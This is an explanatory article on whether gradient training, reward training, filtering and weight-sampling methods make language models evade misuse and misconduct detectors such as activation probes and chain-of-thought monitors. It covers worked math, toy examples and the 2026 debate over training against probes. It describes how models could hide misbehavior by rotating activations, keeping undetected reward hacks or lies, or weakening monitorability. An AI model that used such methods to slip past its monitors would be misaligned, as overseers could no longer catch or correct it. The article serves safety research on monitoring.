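# Evading detectors through gradients and through outcome selection

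## Detectors and the ways an optimizer can use them

A detector is a system that scores or flags an input, an output or a model's internal state so that people can catch something they do not want. Examples include spam filters, programs that look for violence in uploaded photographs, and newer systems that watch language models for misuse by users or misconduct by the models themselves. An optimizer is any procedure that searches for whatever does best on some measure, whether by training a neural network or by rewording an email until it reaches the inbox. When that measure depends on a detector's output, the optimizer moves toward things the detector does not flag. Some of these are harmless, but others are as bad as before and have only lost the features the detector picks up.

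The optimizer can use the detector in two ways. It can follow the detector's gradient, which is the set of rates at which the detector's score changes as the optimizer makes small adjustments. Or it can try things and keep what does well, using only the outcomes.

### What detectors read

Image and text classifiers take inputs that a person could also read. Engineers train them on examples labeled good or bad, and the trained classifier estimates how likely each new example is to be bad. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes text classifiers that guard the company's Claude models against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic generated the training examples from written rules, under which Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with synthesizing the most tightly controlled chemicals. The first version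 of the classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's activations as input. Activations are the internal numbers that the model computes for every token (a word or piece of a word) at every layer. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) describes the baseline method as fitting a logistic regression to one layer's activations on a labeled dataset. Logistic regression multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1.

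Since the model computes its activations anyway, running a probe takes almost no extra compute. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, trained probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about building biological weapons. The best probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the guarded model. Performance depended heavily on how the probe combined its scores from different tokens. Averaging over a long prompt dilutes the signal from a short dangerous passage, and taking the highest value of a running average worked better. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, had the same problem at Google DeepMind. One of their solutions was a probe whose components each keep only the highest-scoring token.

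A chain-of-thought monitor, usually a language model itself, reads another model's written reasoning. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer or act, and this text can reveal a plan that the final answer conceals. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended investing in such monitors but acknowledged that they miss some misbehavior and that the opportunity to monitor reasoning this way may be fragile. By 2026, it was typical for one frontier AI agent to review another's actions and reasoning text, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

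The worry about fragility has also gained support. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties monitors rely on were weakening in the institute's pre-release tests of new models, some faster than the researchers had anticipated. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) points to some causes. Base models that predict text better can also do more reasoning without writing it down, and reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over what its chain of thought contains. OpenAI calls its measures of both imperfect proxies. Neither cause requires training against a monitor, so a monitor may lose some of its power even when nobody is optimizing against it.

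### Scores, thresholds and false positives

Most detectors produce a score, a number that rises with the estimated chance that a case is bad. An operator picks a threshold, and comparing the score with it gives a yes-or-no verdict. With a threshold of 0.80, the detector flags a text that scores 0.91 and passes one that scores 0.62. Some detectors return a verdict directly, without a score, as did the language models that Kramár and colleagues prompted to judge user requests.

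A false positive is a good case that the detector flags. Recall is the share of bad cases that it catches. Neither figure means much alone. For example, a detector that flags everything has perfect recall. Researchers therefore often fix the false positive rate and report the recall at that rate. Suppose a test set holds 1,000 good texts and 100 bad ones, and the tester sets the threshold so that 10 of the good texts (1%) score above it. If 80 of the bad texts also score above it, the detector's recall at a 1% false positive rate is 80%.

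A 1% false positive rate is convenient for research but loose for a product. If 100 of a million requests are bad, the same detector catches 80 of them and wrongly flags 9,999 good requests, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is right. This is why Cunningham and colleagues, in their study of probes that need little compute, used a measure that gives extra weight to performance at low false positive rates, down to one in a thousand.

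Operators can also avoid the problem by using detectors in sequence. In Cunningham, Wei and colleagues' *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a first classifier that uses little compute checks every exchange and sends the suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier that uses more. A flag at the first stage leads to this second check rather than an immediate refusal, so operators can accept many more false positives there. In one version, the first classifier sent about 10% of traffic to the second. The researchers set the second classifier's threshold so that, on its own, it would flag 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations.

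### Probes in production

Probes take little compute, so they are well suited to that first stage, and by late 2026 Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all used them on real traffic. Google runs probes for cyber misuse in user-facing versions of Gemini. In the tests that informed the deployment, Kramár and colleagues accepted the probe's verdict when its score was very high or very low and passed the cases in between, about 8% of the total, to a language model. The combination made fewer errors than either detector alone, though the error bars were wide.

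Anthropic uses a probe to screen all traffic and escalate suspicious exchanges to a combination of a probe and a text classifier. Over a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries, while the first generation of classifiers had increased refusals by 0.38%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, describes the same two-stage system for cyber misuse. OpenAI also monitors its own models for misbehavior. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) places activation probes at "layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring, below a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and further automated investigation, with human responders at the end.

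It is less clear how well these probes withstand deliberate attempts to evade them. Anthropic argues that an attacker can trick a model's final output far more easily than its internal representations. Kramár and colleagues are more cautious, reporting that their methods did not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, which adjust to the defense. Both judgments concern users who write prompts for a fixed model. Robustness to such prompts is weak evidence that a probe will hold up when a developer trains the model against it, because training changes the network that produces the activations.

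### What the optimizer receives and what it changes

Gradient access, the ability to differentiate the detector's score with respect to whatever the optimizer is changing, gives an optimizer the most information. For a color image of 224 by 224 pixels, a single gradient has 150,528 numbers, one for each adjustable value, and together they give the direction in which a small change lowers the score fastest.

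An optimizer that sees only the detector's scores has to discover by trial which changes help. If a rewording lowers a text's score from 0.95 to 0.85, the optimizer has evidence of progress, even though both versions are above the threshold of 0.80. With only verdicts, it would lack that evidence, because the detector flags both versions. A single filtering pass gives the optimizer the least information, since the detector checks a batch once, the operator discards whatever it flags, and no result comes back to guide another attempt. Outcome selection covers everything short of gradient access. The optimizer receives only scores or verdicts on finished samples and favors the samples that do well.

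Optimizers also differ in what they change. An attacker usually changes an input, such as a prompt or a picture, but not the model. Someone running a model can change the sampled output, for example by generating several answers and choosing among them. A developer can change the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds to every later prompt.

Reinforcement learning is the usual way to change a model's weights based on outcomes. The model is called a policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible output a probability for each prompt. The policy produces samples, some procedure gives each finished sample a number called a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-reward outputs more probable and low-reward outputs less probable. This cycle often repeats many thousands of times. Reward training is reinforcement learning in which a detector's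 output is part of the reward, perhaps as a deduction for every flagged answer. The algorithm computes gradients of the policy's own probabilities, but no gradient passes through the detector, which only supplies a number that affects how much the algorithm raises or lowers each sample's probability.

Filtering does not change the model's weights. It keeps the samples that pass the detector or, in best-of-n, draws n samples (for example, 16) for the same prompt and gives the user only the one with the best score.

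Any kind of access can go with any target of change:

| Access to the detector | Changing an input | Changing a sampled output | Changing the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Shift an image's pixels along the gradient | Nudge the model's activations along the gradient while it writes | Train the model with a probe's score as a penalty to minimize |
| Scores | Try many edits of a prompt and keep the lowest-scoring one | Best-of-n | Reward training on the score |
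| Verdicts | Reword a prompt until it passes | Draw new answers until one passes | Reward training with a fixed penalty per flag |
| A single filtering pass | Drop flagged prompts from a batch | Withhold flagged answers | Filter a dataset once, then train on what is left |

In the last cell, the filter doesn't change any weights, but the training that follows does. The grid helps in reading the evidence because comparisons of gradients with rewards often change two things at once. A classic gradient attack alters the pixels of one image, while reward training alters a whole model. If the two lead to different kinds of evasion, the cause may be the access to the detector or what the optimizer could change. Comparing methods within one column isolates the effect of access, because the optimizer changes the same kind of thing in each.

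A detector can look more robust against one method merely because that method moved the model's outputs less, so a comparison also has to account for how far each method moved them. Researchers measure this with the KL divergence between the changed model's output distribution and the original's. It is the average, over outputs drawn from the changed model, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each output has become, and it is zero when the two distributions are identical. If the original model answers a question with yes half the time and no half the time, and the changed model always answers yes, then yes has become twice as probable and the divergence is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. Developers often subtract a multiple of the divergence from the reward, which keeps the policy near its starting point. The same measure applies to best-of-n, which shifts the output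 distribution without changing any weights.

### Evasion and real improvement

The question is whether following a detector's gradient and selecting on its outputs produce different evasions, and when either one improves behavior instead. The detector's alarm rate alone can't answer this. Suppose a model answers all 100 test prompts badly and the detector flags 80 of the answers. After optimization, the detector flags 5. The model may now answer the other 95 prompts well, or all 100 answers may be as bad as before, with the detector missing 95 of them.

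Evasion means that the unwanted behavior continues but the detector no longer flags it. In text-level evasion, the model produces different text, which would also fool the detector on the original model. Jailbreakers recruited by Anthropic did something similar when they got models to refer to dangerous chemicals by innocuous names, and a classifier that read only the answers didn't flag them. In activation-level evasion, the model represents the same text differently inside, so a probe no longer responds to it. Anyone who has kept the original model can tell the two apart by running the new text through it with the original probe. If the probe flags the text, the change is in the activations; otherwise the text itself has changed, either to evade the probe or because the unwanted behavior has stopped.

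Telling whether answers have improved or only evade the detector takes evidence from outside the optimization. People can read the answers, or a program may be able to check the result, such as whether code works. Failing that, researchers use a held-out detector, one that played no part in the optimization. If the held-out detector still flags the answers but the original no longer does, evasion is the likely explanation. If neither flags them, that is weaker evidence of improvement, since detectors trained on similar data may well miss the same things.

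## The mathematics of the three routes

A developer who wants a detector to flag less of a model's output has three main routes: train the model on a loss backpropagated through the detector, train it on a reward that includes the detector's output, or filter its samples. A single objective covers the first two routes, and its gradient shows how they differ.

### The objective and its gradient

Let y be a text that the model writes, θ the model's weights, and π(y) the probability that a model with those weights writes y. R(y) is the task reward, for example 1 if a program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. D(y, θ) is the detector's score. A text classifier's score depends only on y. A probe's score also depends on θ, because the weights determine the activations that the model computes for y. The developer maximizes the average task reward minus λ times the average detector score, where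 λ sets the size of the penalty:

J(θ) = E[R(y) − λD(y, θ)]

E is the average over texts sampled from the model, so J(θ) is a sum over all possible texts of π(y) times (R(y) − λD(y, θ)). The weights affect each product in two places, the probability and the detector's score, and the product rule gives one term for each. Since ∇π(y) equals π(y)∇log π(y), both terms are again averages over sampled texts:

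∇J(θ) = E[(R(y) − λD(y, θ)) ∇log π(y)] − λE[∇D(y, θ)]

*Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) gives this two-part formula for any average in which the same parameters affect both the sampling and the quantity averaged. The part with ∇log π(y) is called the score-function term, because statisticians call ∇log π the score, which is unrelated to the detector's score. The part with ∇D is called the pathwise term.

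The score-function term makes some texts more likely and others less likely. The gradient ∇log π(y) is the direction in which the weights move to make y more probable, and R(y) − λD(y, θ) determines how far they move and whether they move along that direction or against it. The pathwise term changes the detector's score for a fixed text.

A toy model with two weights illustrates the difference. One weight sets the probability p that the model writes a bad text rather than a good one, and the other sets the probe's score s on the bad text. The bad text gets a task reward of 1, and the good text gets a task reward of 0 and a probe score of 0. With λ = 5, the objective is p(1 − 5s). If s starts at 0.8, the bad text's net reward is 1 − 4 = −3, so the score-function term lowers p. The pathwise term lowers s without changing p. Once s falls below 0.2, the bad text's net reward becomes positive,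 and the score-function term starts to raise p. Training with both terms can therefore first lower the probe's score on the bad text and then make that text more common. In a real network, the same weights affect both p and s, so the two effects are not as separate as they are here.

As Schulman and colleagues explain, the score-function term requires only the sampled values and works even when those values jump. The pathwise term requires derivatives, and its formula fails for a step function. A verdict is a step function because it is 0 on one side of the threshold and 1 on the other. Its slope is zero everywhere except at the threshold, so differentiating it gives an optimizer no direction for improvement.

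The pathwise term is also zero for a detector that reads only finished text, because changing the model's weights cannot change the score of a text that is already written. So when the optimizer is changing a model's weights, the pathwise term matters mainly for probes and other detectors that read the model's internals. A developer can make the term nonzero for a text detector by feeding it a continuous blend of tokens instead of sampled ones.

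When both terms are available, the pathwise term is usually less noisy to estimate. The noise in the score-function estimate often grows in proportion to the number of sampled variables, and a long answer contains thousands of sampled tokens.

### What reward training leaves out

*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* distinguishes adding a probe's score to the reward from differentiating through it in the loss. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reduces the loss for reward training to the log-probability of each sampled text multiplied by the advantage, which measures how much better than average the text did. The software differentiates the log-probability and treats the advantage as a constant. PPO and GRPO, the most common algorithms for language models, compute the advantage differently and limit the size of each update, but in both,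 D(y, θ) enters only through the reward. Standard reward training therefore keeps the score-function term and drops the pathwise term, which contains ∇D(y, θ).

Sometimes the pathwise term is exactly zero, so there is no need to drop it. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks, used probe scores as rewards for correcting hallucinated claims. It ran the probes on a frozen copy of the model, and the trained weights cannot affect that copy's activations.

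If the probe reads the model being trained, the omitted term is generally not zero, and the update is no longer the full gradient of J. The KL penalty shows how much such an omission can matter. It is also an average of a quantity that depends on the weights, the log of the ratio of π(y) to the original model's probability for y. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that some widely used training code differentiates an estimate of this quantity directly, which gives only the pathwise part. For the plain estimate, that part averages to zero, so the penalty adds noise without restraining the policy. In a small test, the divergence rose when it should have fallen. With another common estimate, training converged to a different policy from the intended one. For a KL penalty, the score-function term contains all of the useful gradient,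 but no such identity holds for a probe, whose pathwise term can be large.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that the model always writes the same bad text. Every sample gets the same reward, so every advantage is zero and reward training makes no update, however high the probe's score. Backpropagating a loss through the probe would still lower the score.

In less extreme cases, reward training does change activations, because the weights that set the probabilities of texts also produce the activations. This can raise or lower the detector's score for a given text. But the update contains no measurement of which internal change would lower the score, and researchers disagree about how much protection that gives over a long training run.

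### How far filtering can shift the outputs

Filtering does not change θ, so it can change only which texts reach the user, not the activations that produce a given text. A filter that discards flagged outputs divides the probability of every remaining output by the share that passes. If 81% of outputs pass, each remaining output becomes 1/0.81, or about 1.23, times as likely.

Best-of-n can do more, but it can return y only if at least one of its n draws is y. Each draw is y with probability π(y), so the chance of returning y is at most n times π(y). This limit holds for any detector or reward because it doesn't depend on how the winner is selected.

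The exact formula, from *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), gives the same bound. It assumes that no two outputs have the same reward. Let F be the probability that one draw does no better than y, and G the probability that it does strictly worse, so F − G is π(y), the probability that one draw is y. The winner is y when all n draws do no better than y but not all of them do worse, which has probability Fⁿ − Gⁿ. This equals (F − G) times a sum of n products of F and G. Since F and G are at most 1, the sum is at most n, so the probability is at most nπ(y). A rare output with the highest reward nearly reaches this bound. If one draw returns it with probability 1 in 10,000, best-of-16 returns it about 15.99 times as often.

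The same reasoning limits how far best-of-n moves the whole distribution. If each individual output is very improbable, an output's position in the ranking behaves like a random number u between 0 and 1. The highest of n such numbers has density nuⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of that density gives log n + (n − 1)E[log u], and E[log u] is −1/n for the highest of n draws, so

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

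With natural logarithms, this is 1.84 for n = 16 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. Drawing more than 60 times as many samples adds only about 4.

Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula is an upper bound, although many papers used it as an equality. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, like the yes-or-no model described earlier. As n increases, the formula grows without limit, but the model's divergence never exceeds log 2. The formula is accurate when the model is unlikely to produce the same output twice among its n draws.

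Best-of-n also doesn't depend on the size of the rewards, only on their order. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) note that multiplying every reward by a positive constant doesn't change which output is selected. Once the penalty is big enough to put flagged outputs at the bottom of the ranking, increasing it further has no effect. Sriraman and Block show that reward hacking, in which selection finds outputs that the reward overrates, is still possible when n is large.

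The bound applies to one round of selection. If a developer trains a model to reproduce the best-of-16 distribution exactly and then applies best-of-16 to the new model, the result is the original model's best-of-256 distribution, and the bound rises to 256-fold.

### Where reward training with a KL penalty ends up

Reward training has no n, but a KL penalty gives it a comparable limit. Let π₀ be the original model, r(y) the total reward including any penalty from the detector, and β the weight of the KL penalty. Training maximizes

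E[r(y)] − β KL(π, π₀)

If r doesn't depend on the weights, the best possible policy is

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve the formula for r, which gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z, and substitute this into the objective. The π₀ terms cancel, leaving β log Z − β KL(π, π*). Only the divergence depends on π, and it is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) uses this argument to prove that the optimum is unique, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) reaches the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier.

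The reward is now in an exponent, so its size matters a great deal. With β = 0.2, one extra point of reward multiplies an output's probability relative to the others by exp(5), or about 148.

### A worked example

Suppose 80% of a model's outputs are good, 19% are bad and the detector flags them, and 1% are bad and the detector misses them. The detector has no false positives and catches 19 of every 20 bad outputs.

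Filtering removes the 19%. Of the 81% that pass, one part in 81 is bad, or 1.2%.

Suppose a developer uses the same detector in reward training, on a task where bad behavior increases reward. For example, a program that special-cases the tests may pass them more often than an honest attempt. A bad output gets a bonus of 1, a flagged output loses 5, and β is 0.2.

| Output | Original share | Reward r | exp(r/β) | Share times exp(r/β) | Share at the optimum |
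|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 80% | 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 35% |
| Bad and flagged | 19% | −4 | 0.000000002 | almost 0 | almost 0% |
| Bad and missed | 1% | 1 | 148.4 | 1.48 | 65% |

The detector's alarms have stopped, but 65% of the outputs are bad, up from 20% before training. The bonus causes this increase by favoring bad outputs that the detector misses. Without it, the penalty still removes flagged outputs, but good outputs and missed bad ones both have a reward of 0, so they keep their original proportions relative to each other. The optimum then leaves 1.2% bad, as filtering does.

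Best-of-n on the same reward returns a bad output that the detector misses whenever one is among the n draws, because that output has the highest reward. For n = 16, the chance of this is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or 14.9%, just under the 16-fold limit of 16%. At about n = 105 the chance reaches 65%, and the mixture of outputs is almost the same as under reward training. So in this example, filtering on the detector alone is safer than reward training mainly because it ignores the bonus, and best-of-16 on the full reward is safer because it optimizes the reward less strongly.

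The share of missed bad outputs also depends on β, rising from 3.3% at β = 1 to 8.5% at β = 0.5 and 99.6% at β = 0.1. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this concentration to maximizing expected reward itself, which the KL term only counteracts. Lambert reports that many adaptations of the standard code for training reasoning models turn the KL term off.

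Even with a KL penalty, updating the reference model can remove the limit on how far training shifts the model. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026), which concerns image generators, points out that the exponential factors accumulate with each update. In the example, a second round at β = 0.2 that starts from the 65% model ends at 99.6%.

When the loss passes through a probe, the optimizer may also be able to change the activations while the text stays fixed. In that case, all the bad outputs, which are 20% of the total, pass the probe. The texts and their probabilities are the same as before, so the KL divergence and the KL penalty are both zero. If reward training then continues with the bonus, no flagged outputs are left to suppress, and the optimum is 97% bad.

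Such a change is possible in principle because the same function can have many internal representations. One block of a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, multiplies its activations x by a matrix A, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a matrix B. Let Q be a rotation, and suppose x becomes Qx, A becomes AQᵀ and B becomes QB. Since QᵀQ is the identity, AQᵀQx equals Ax, so the nonlinear function receives the same input as before and the block's output is the old output rotated by Q. The next block can be adjusted in the same way, and the last layer can undo the rotation. But a linear probe that computed w·x now computes w·Qx. For example, a probe with weights (1, 0) gives a reading of 3 when the activations are (3, 0). A quarter turn changes the activations to (0, 3) and the reading to 0.

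*QuaRot* (2024) uses this invariance for an unrelated purpose, running language models at low numerical precision. The invariance holds for models that normalize activations by their length, which a rotation preserves. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that it does not hold for every rotation under LayerNorm, an older method that also subtracts the mean. The rotation proves only that the same text can get different probe scores. Gradient training does not have to produce a rotation, and may produce a smaller change that affects the probe's score only on bad texts.

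### Idealizations in the example

The percentages for reward training are calculated for the best of all possible output distributions. A real network cannot represent all of these distributions, and a real training run stops before it reaches the best one. The example also assumes that each group is uniform and that the detector never changes. The 65% results mostly from two further assumptions.

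One is that the detector always misses the same outputs. If it instead missed each bad output at random 5% of the time, with the same overall recall, every bad output would receive an average reward of 1 − 5 × 0.95 = −3.75, and about two outputs in a billion would be bad at the optimum. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyzes random errors of this kind in GRPO with a correct-or-incorrect reward. In their model, the outcome depends only on whether the grader approves good outputs more often than bad ones. If it does, bad outputs disappear, and errors only slow the process. If it approves bad outputs more often, they come to dominate. When the researchers artificially corrupted the rewards while training a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks, accuracy rose or fell as the theory predicted. The result doesn't cover detectors that consistently miss the same outputs, as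 learned detectors tend to do because they give the same input the same score every time.

The other assumption is that the original model already produces the missed outputs 1% of the time. At 0.01%, the same reward and the same β would leave only 1.8% bad. An output that starts with zero probability stays at zero, since multiplying zero by any factor gives zero. Rad and colleagues find the same barrier in their training dynamics. In practice, a very low probability can also be a barrier, because a training run has to sample an evasion before it can reinforce it. An evasion that turns up once in a billion outputs may never be reinforced.

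The case in which all 20% pass assumes that the optimizer can move every bad text across the probe's threshold without changing what the model writes. The rotation shows that this is possible for some probes and architectures, but experiments are needed to find out how easily training does it.

### Sampling weights instead of texts

Only gradients through a probe put pressure on activations when the optimizer samples texts from a single set of weights, but if it samples the weights themselves, activations can come under pressure without those gradients.

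Evolution strategies work this way. The optimizer makes many copies of a model, adds different random noise to the weights of each, measures how well each copy does, and moves the original toward the noise of the better copies. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, write the update as

∇E[F(θ + σε)] = (1/σ) E[F(θ + σε) ε]

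where ε is the random noise, σ its scale and F the overall result for one copy. Nobody differentiates F. The formula is a score-function estimate, but the sampled object is a set of weights rather than a text.

If F includes a probe's output, the probe reads each copy's own activations. Two copies may write identical texts and still get different results, because the noise has changed how they represent those texts. If F is smooth, then as σ shrinks the average update approaches the full gradient of J, including the pathwise term that reward training drops.

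Evolution strategies can lower a probe's readings using only its pass/fail verdicts. Suppose every copy writes the same bad text, and the probe's readings across the copies follow a bell curve centered one standard deviation above the threshold. About 16% of the copies pass. Their noise vectors point, on average, toward weights that give lower readings, so the update moves the model that way and more copies pass in the next round. The share of copies that pass varies smoothly with θ, even though a single verdict has no useful slope. Salimans and colleagues describe the effect as a Gaussian blur applied to the objective. Reward training on the same text would make no update. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) draws the same distinction in general terms, saying that reinforcement learning searches by changing the probabilities of actions, while evolution strategies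 search the parameters directly.

The method is practical for language models. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained all the weights of models with up to 8 billion parameters, using only 30 noisy copies per round. On the Countdown arithmetic puzzle, the method raised one 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 10.0% to 60.5%, while the best reinforcement learning run reached 32.5%. Each copy always chose its most probable next token, so every difference in reward came from the weights. Qiu and colleagues also report that evolution strategies were less prone to reward hacking than reinforcement learning. But their rewards depended on the text alone, so the finding doesn't show whether the same would hold with a probe.

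Even a single round of selection can work. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added random noise to a pretrained model's weights, kept the copies that scored best on a task and combined their answers by vote. With 50 copies voting, this mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies at equal training compute. The share of random changes that helped was higher in larger models. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) casts doubt on how much of the improvement comes from changes inside the model. It reports gains as large, and sometimes larger, from freezing the model and adding a fixed random bias to its output scores for each token. Good results on a text task therefore do not show that selection found useful new representations. But an output bias cannot change the score of a probe at an earlier layer on a fixed text, so selection could lower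 that score only by changing the weights before the probe.

The pressure is limited because evaluating one copy yields only one number, whereas a gradient through the probe yields a number for every weight. The noise must also be large enough to change the probe's reading but small enough to keep the model competent. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) tested 300 noisy copies at each of several noise levels and found that, after 100 rounds of training, large noise almost never produced a better model.

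Choosing among checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training, is a simpler way to sample weights. A developer who runs a probe on 20 checkpoints and releases the one with the fewest flags uses only the probe's verdicts, but this choice favors any checkpoint whose activations the probe classifies poorly. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes, based on experiments with small transformers, that separate training runs, and checkpoints within one run, compute the same function up to a rotation of their activations. If that also holds for large models, a probe fitted to one checkpoint could lose accuracy on another even when both produce equally bad text.

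The n-fold bound also applies to choosing among checkpoints. If the probe has a 1% chance of failing on each checkpoint, the chance of choosing one of 20 on which it fails is at most 20%. The same bound applies to choosing among random seeds or training settings. A developer who keeps gradients from flowing through the probe during reward training, but then uses the probe to decide which run to release, restores some of the pressure on activations.

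## Two opposed views on gradients and rewards

Reward training leaves out the part of the gradient that indicates how to lower a probe's reading on a fixed text. Researchers disagree about whether this changes the result of a long training run. Critics of probe rewards think it only slows training down, so a probe in the reward eventually leads to the same evasions as a loss backpropagated through the probe. Defenders think a reward leads to different or fewer evasions because it acts on what the model writes. Much of the argument took place in blog posts and comment threads in 2026, after Goodfire began using probes as rewards.

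### The most forbidden technique

An older warning against training on interpretability tools at all underlies this dispute. Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside neural networks, and probes are among its tools. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, wrote in 2022 that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." He argued that optimizing against a detector of unaligned thoughts produces some thoughts that are more aligned and some that are only harder to detect.

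The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), turned the warning into a rule. An AI produces an output X by some method M, which people analyze with a technique T. Under the rule, developers may train on X but never on M or T, because they use T to learn whether the model is misbehaving, and training on T teaches the model to defeat it.

Mowshowitz wrote mainly about chain-of-thought monitors and extended the rule to indirect uses of them. If a monitor catches a model exploiting bugs in its training tasks and the developers fix those bugs, the remaining bugs are the ones whose exploitation the monitor misses, and further training may teach the model to exploit them. Mowshowitz also quotes a children's story parody written by the researcher known as Davidad. In it, Frog puts a model's chain of thought inside stop_gradient, a programming instruction that blocks gradients,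 and announces that there will be no more optimization pressure on it. Toad replies, "But there is still selection pressure," and Frog has to agree.

*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique?* explains the ban by analogy with natural selection. Training for capabilities creates bad behaviors, and training on interpretability tools removes the ones the tools catch. More capabilities training then creates new ones. After many rounds, the behaviors that remain are ones no tool catches. Because the argument depends on repetition, the post would allow a single round with no capabilities training after it. The argument applies with or without gradients from the probe, so people who accept it see no reason to exempt a probe that only supplies a reward.

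### The case that every route ends in the same evasions

The critics are not reassured by the missing gradient through the probe, because reinforcement learning is meant for problems without a usable gradient and finds exploits anyway. A program that learns a board game, for example, cannot differentiate the final result with respect to its moves, but it can still learn to win. On this view, if a model exploits a term in the loss and the developer moves that term into the reward, the term is still flawed and the optimizer is now noisier.

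A slower optimizer might take longer to find evasions, but the critics answer that it also takes longer to remove the bad behavior. A loss backpropagated through the probe could suppress a flagged lie almost immediately, while a reward makes flagged lies less common only gradually. In the meantime, the model keeps sampling lies, some of which may get past the probe.

This point is weaker than it first appears. Such a loss quickly reduces the probe's reading, but that is an advantage of the gradient route only if the lies disappear too. In the toy model with two weights, the reading could fall while the bad text stayed just as common.

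The critics' most concrete argument concerns rare evasions. Suppose a probe is so accurate that only one sample in 10,000 is a lie that it misses. The critics consider this accuracy unrealistic but still insufficient. A run of 10,000 samples has a 63% chance of including at least one such lie, and a run of 100,000 will include about ten. These lies avoid the penalty, and if lying also helps with the task, they receive more reward than honest answers would, so training makes them more probable. If every round of training raised their odds by 10%, they would grow from one sample in 10,000 to half of all samples in 97 rounds.

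The critics draw a comparison with mathematics, where models trained with reinforcement learning can now make some discoveries at the first attempt. If reinforcement learning could not find behavior as rare as one sample in 10,000, then before that training these models would have been able to make the same discoveries within 10,000 attempts, which the critics find implausible. They also expect developers to keep increasing the amount of reinforcement learning, so an evasion too rare for one year's training runs to find may be found in the next year's.

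The argument requires the missed lies to have something in common. If the probe misses one lie because of an odd name in the prompt and another because of an unusual line break, making the first more probable barely affects the second. But if it misses lies told in a legalistic tone, for example, training can teach the model to use that tone on every prompt. Learned detectors often have consistent weaknesses of this kind, which supports the critics, though a miss rate alone does not show whether a given probe has one.

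The critics allow one exception. If the model never samples an evasion during training, rewards may be unable to teach it one that a gradient through the probe would have reached. But they doubt that any probe is good enough for this to matter.

### Evasions that spread to other probes

Some participants in the debate go further and conjecture that reward training is worse than training through the probe. They expect the gradient through a probe to break only that probe, but they expect reward training to teach the model to think in ways that many probes miss.

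The conjecture has some geometric support. A linear probe's reading falls fastest when the activations move along the direction of the probe's weights, but this movement may barely change a different probe's reading. Suppose probe A reads the first of two activations, probe B reads the second, and a certain lie produces the values (3, 3). Training through A's gradient might change these to (0, 3), so that A misses the lie and B still catches it. A model trained on A's reward might instead learn to phrase the lie so that it produces (0.5, 0.5), and both probes would miss it.

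The example assumes that A and B read unrelated directions. Two probes trained on the same examples at the same layer often read similar directions, in which case either kind of training could defeat both. Rewording also leaves evidence that a shift in activations does not, because a person or a text classifier can read the new wording. So if the conjecture is right, the developers worst affected would be those who rely on spare probes to check their work.

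### The case that the routes differ in kind

*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* (2026), by williawa, makes a detailed case for putting probes in the reward. The post accepts Yudkowsky's warning but points out that it doesn't establish how much better behavior and how much hidden misbehavior training will produce. Two training methods may both produce some of each, but one may produce far less hidden misbehavior.

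Suppose a model makes 32 attempts at its training tasks, and a probe flags 16 of them as reward hacking, which here means exploiting a flaw in the task instead of doing it. Because the developer started with an accurate probe, very few of the 16 unflagged attempts are hacks, so training reinforces almost entirely honest work. In this account, reinforcement learning selects from variation that the model's behavior already contains. If honesty explains 99% of the variation in the probe's score and probe failure explains 1%, and if the model can learn either about equally easily, training will increase honesty much faster than probe failure.

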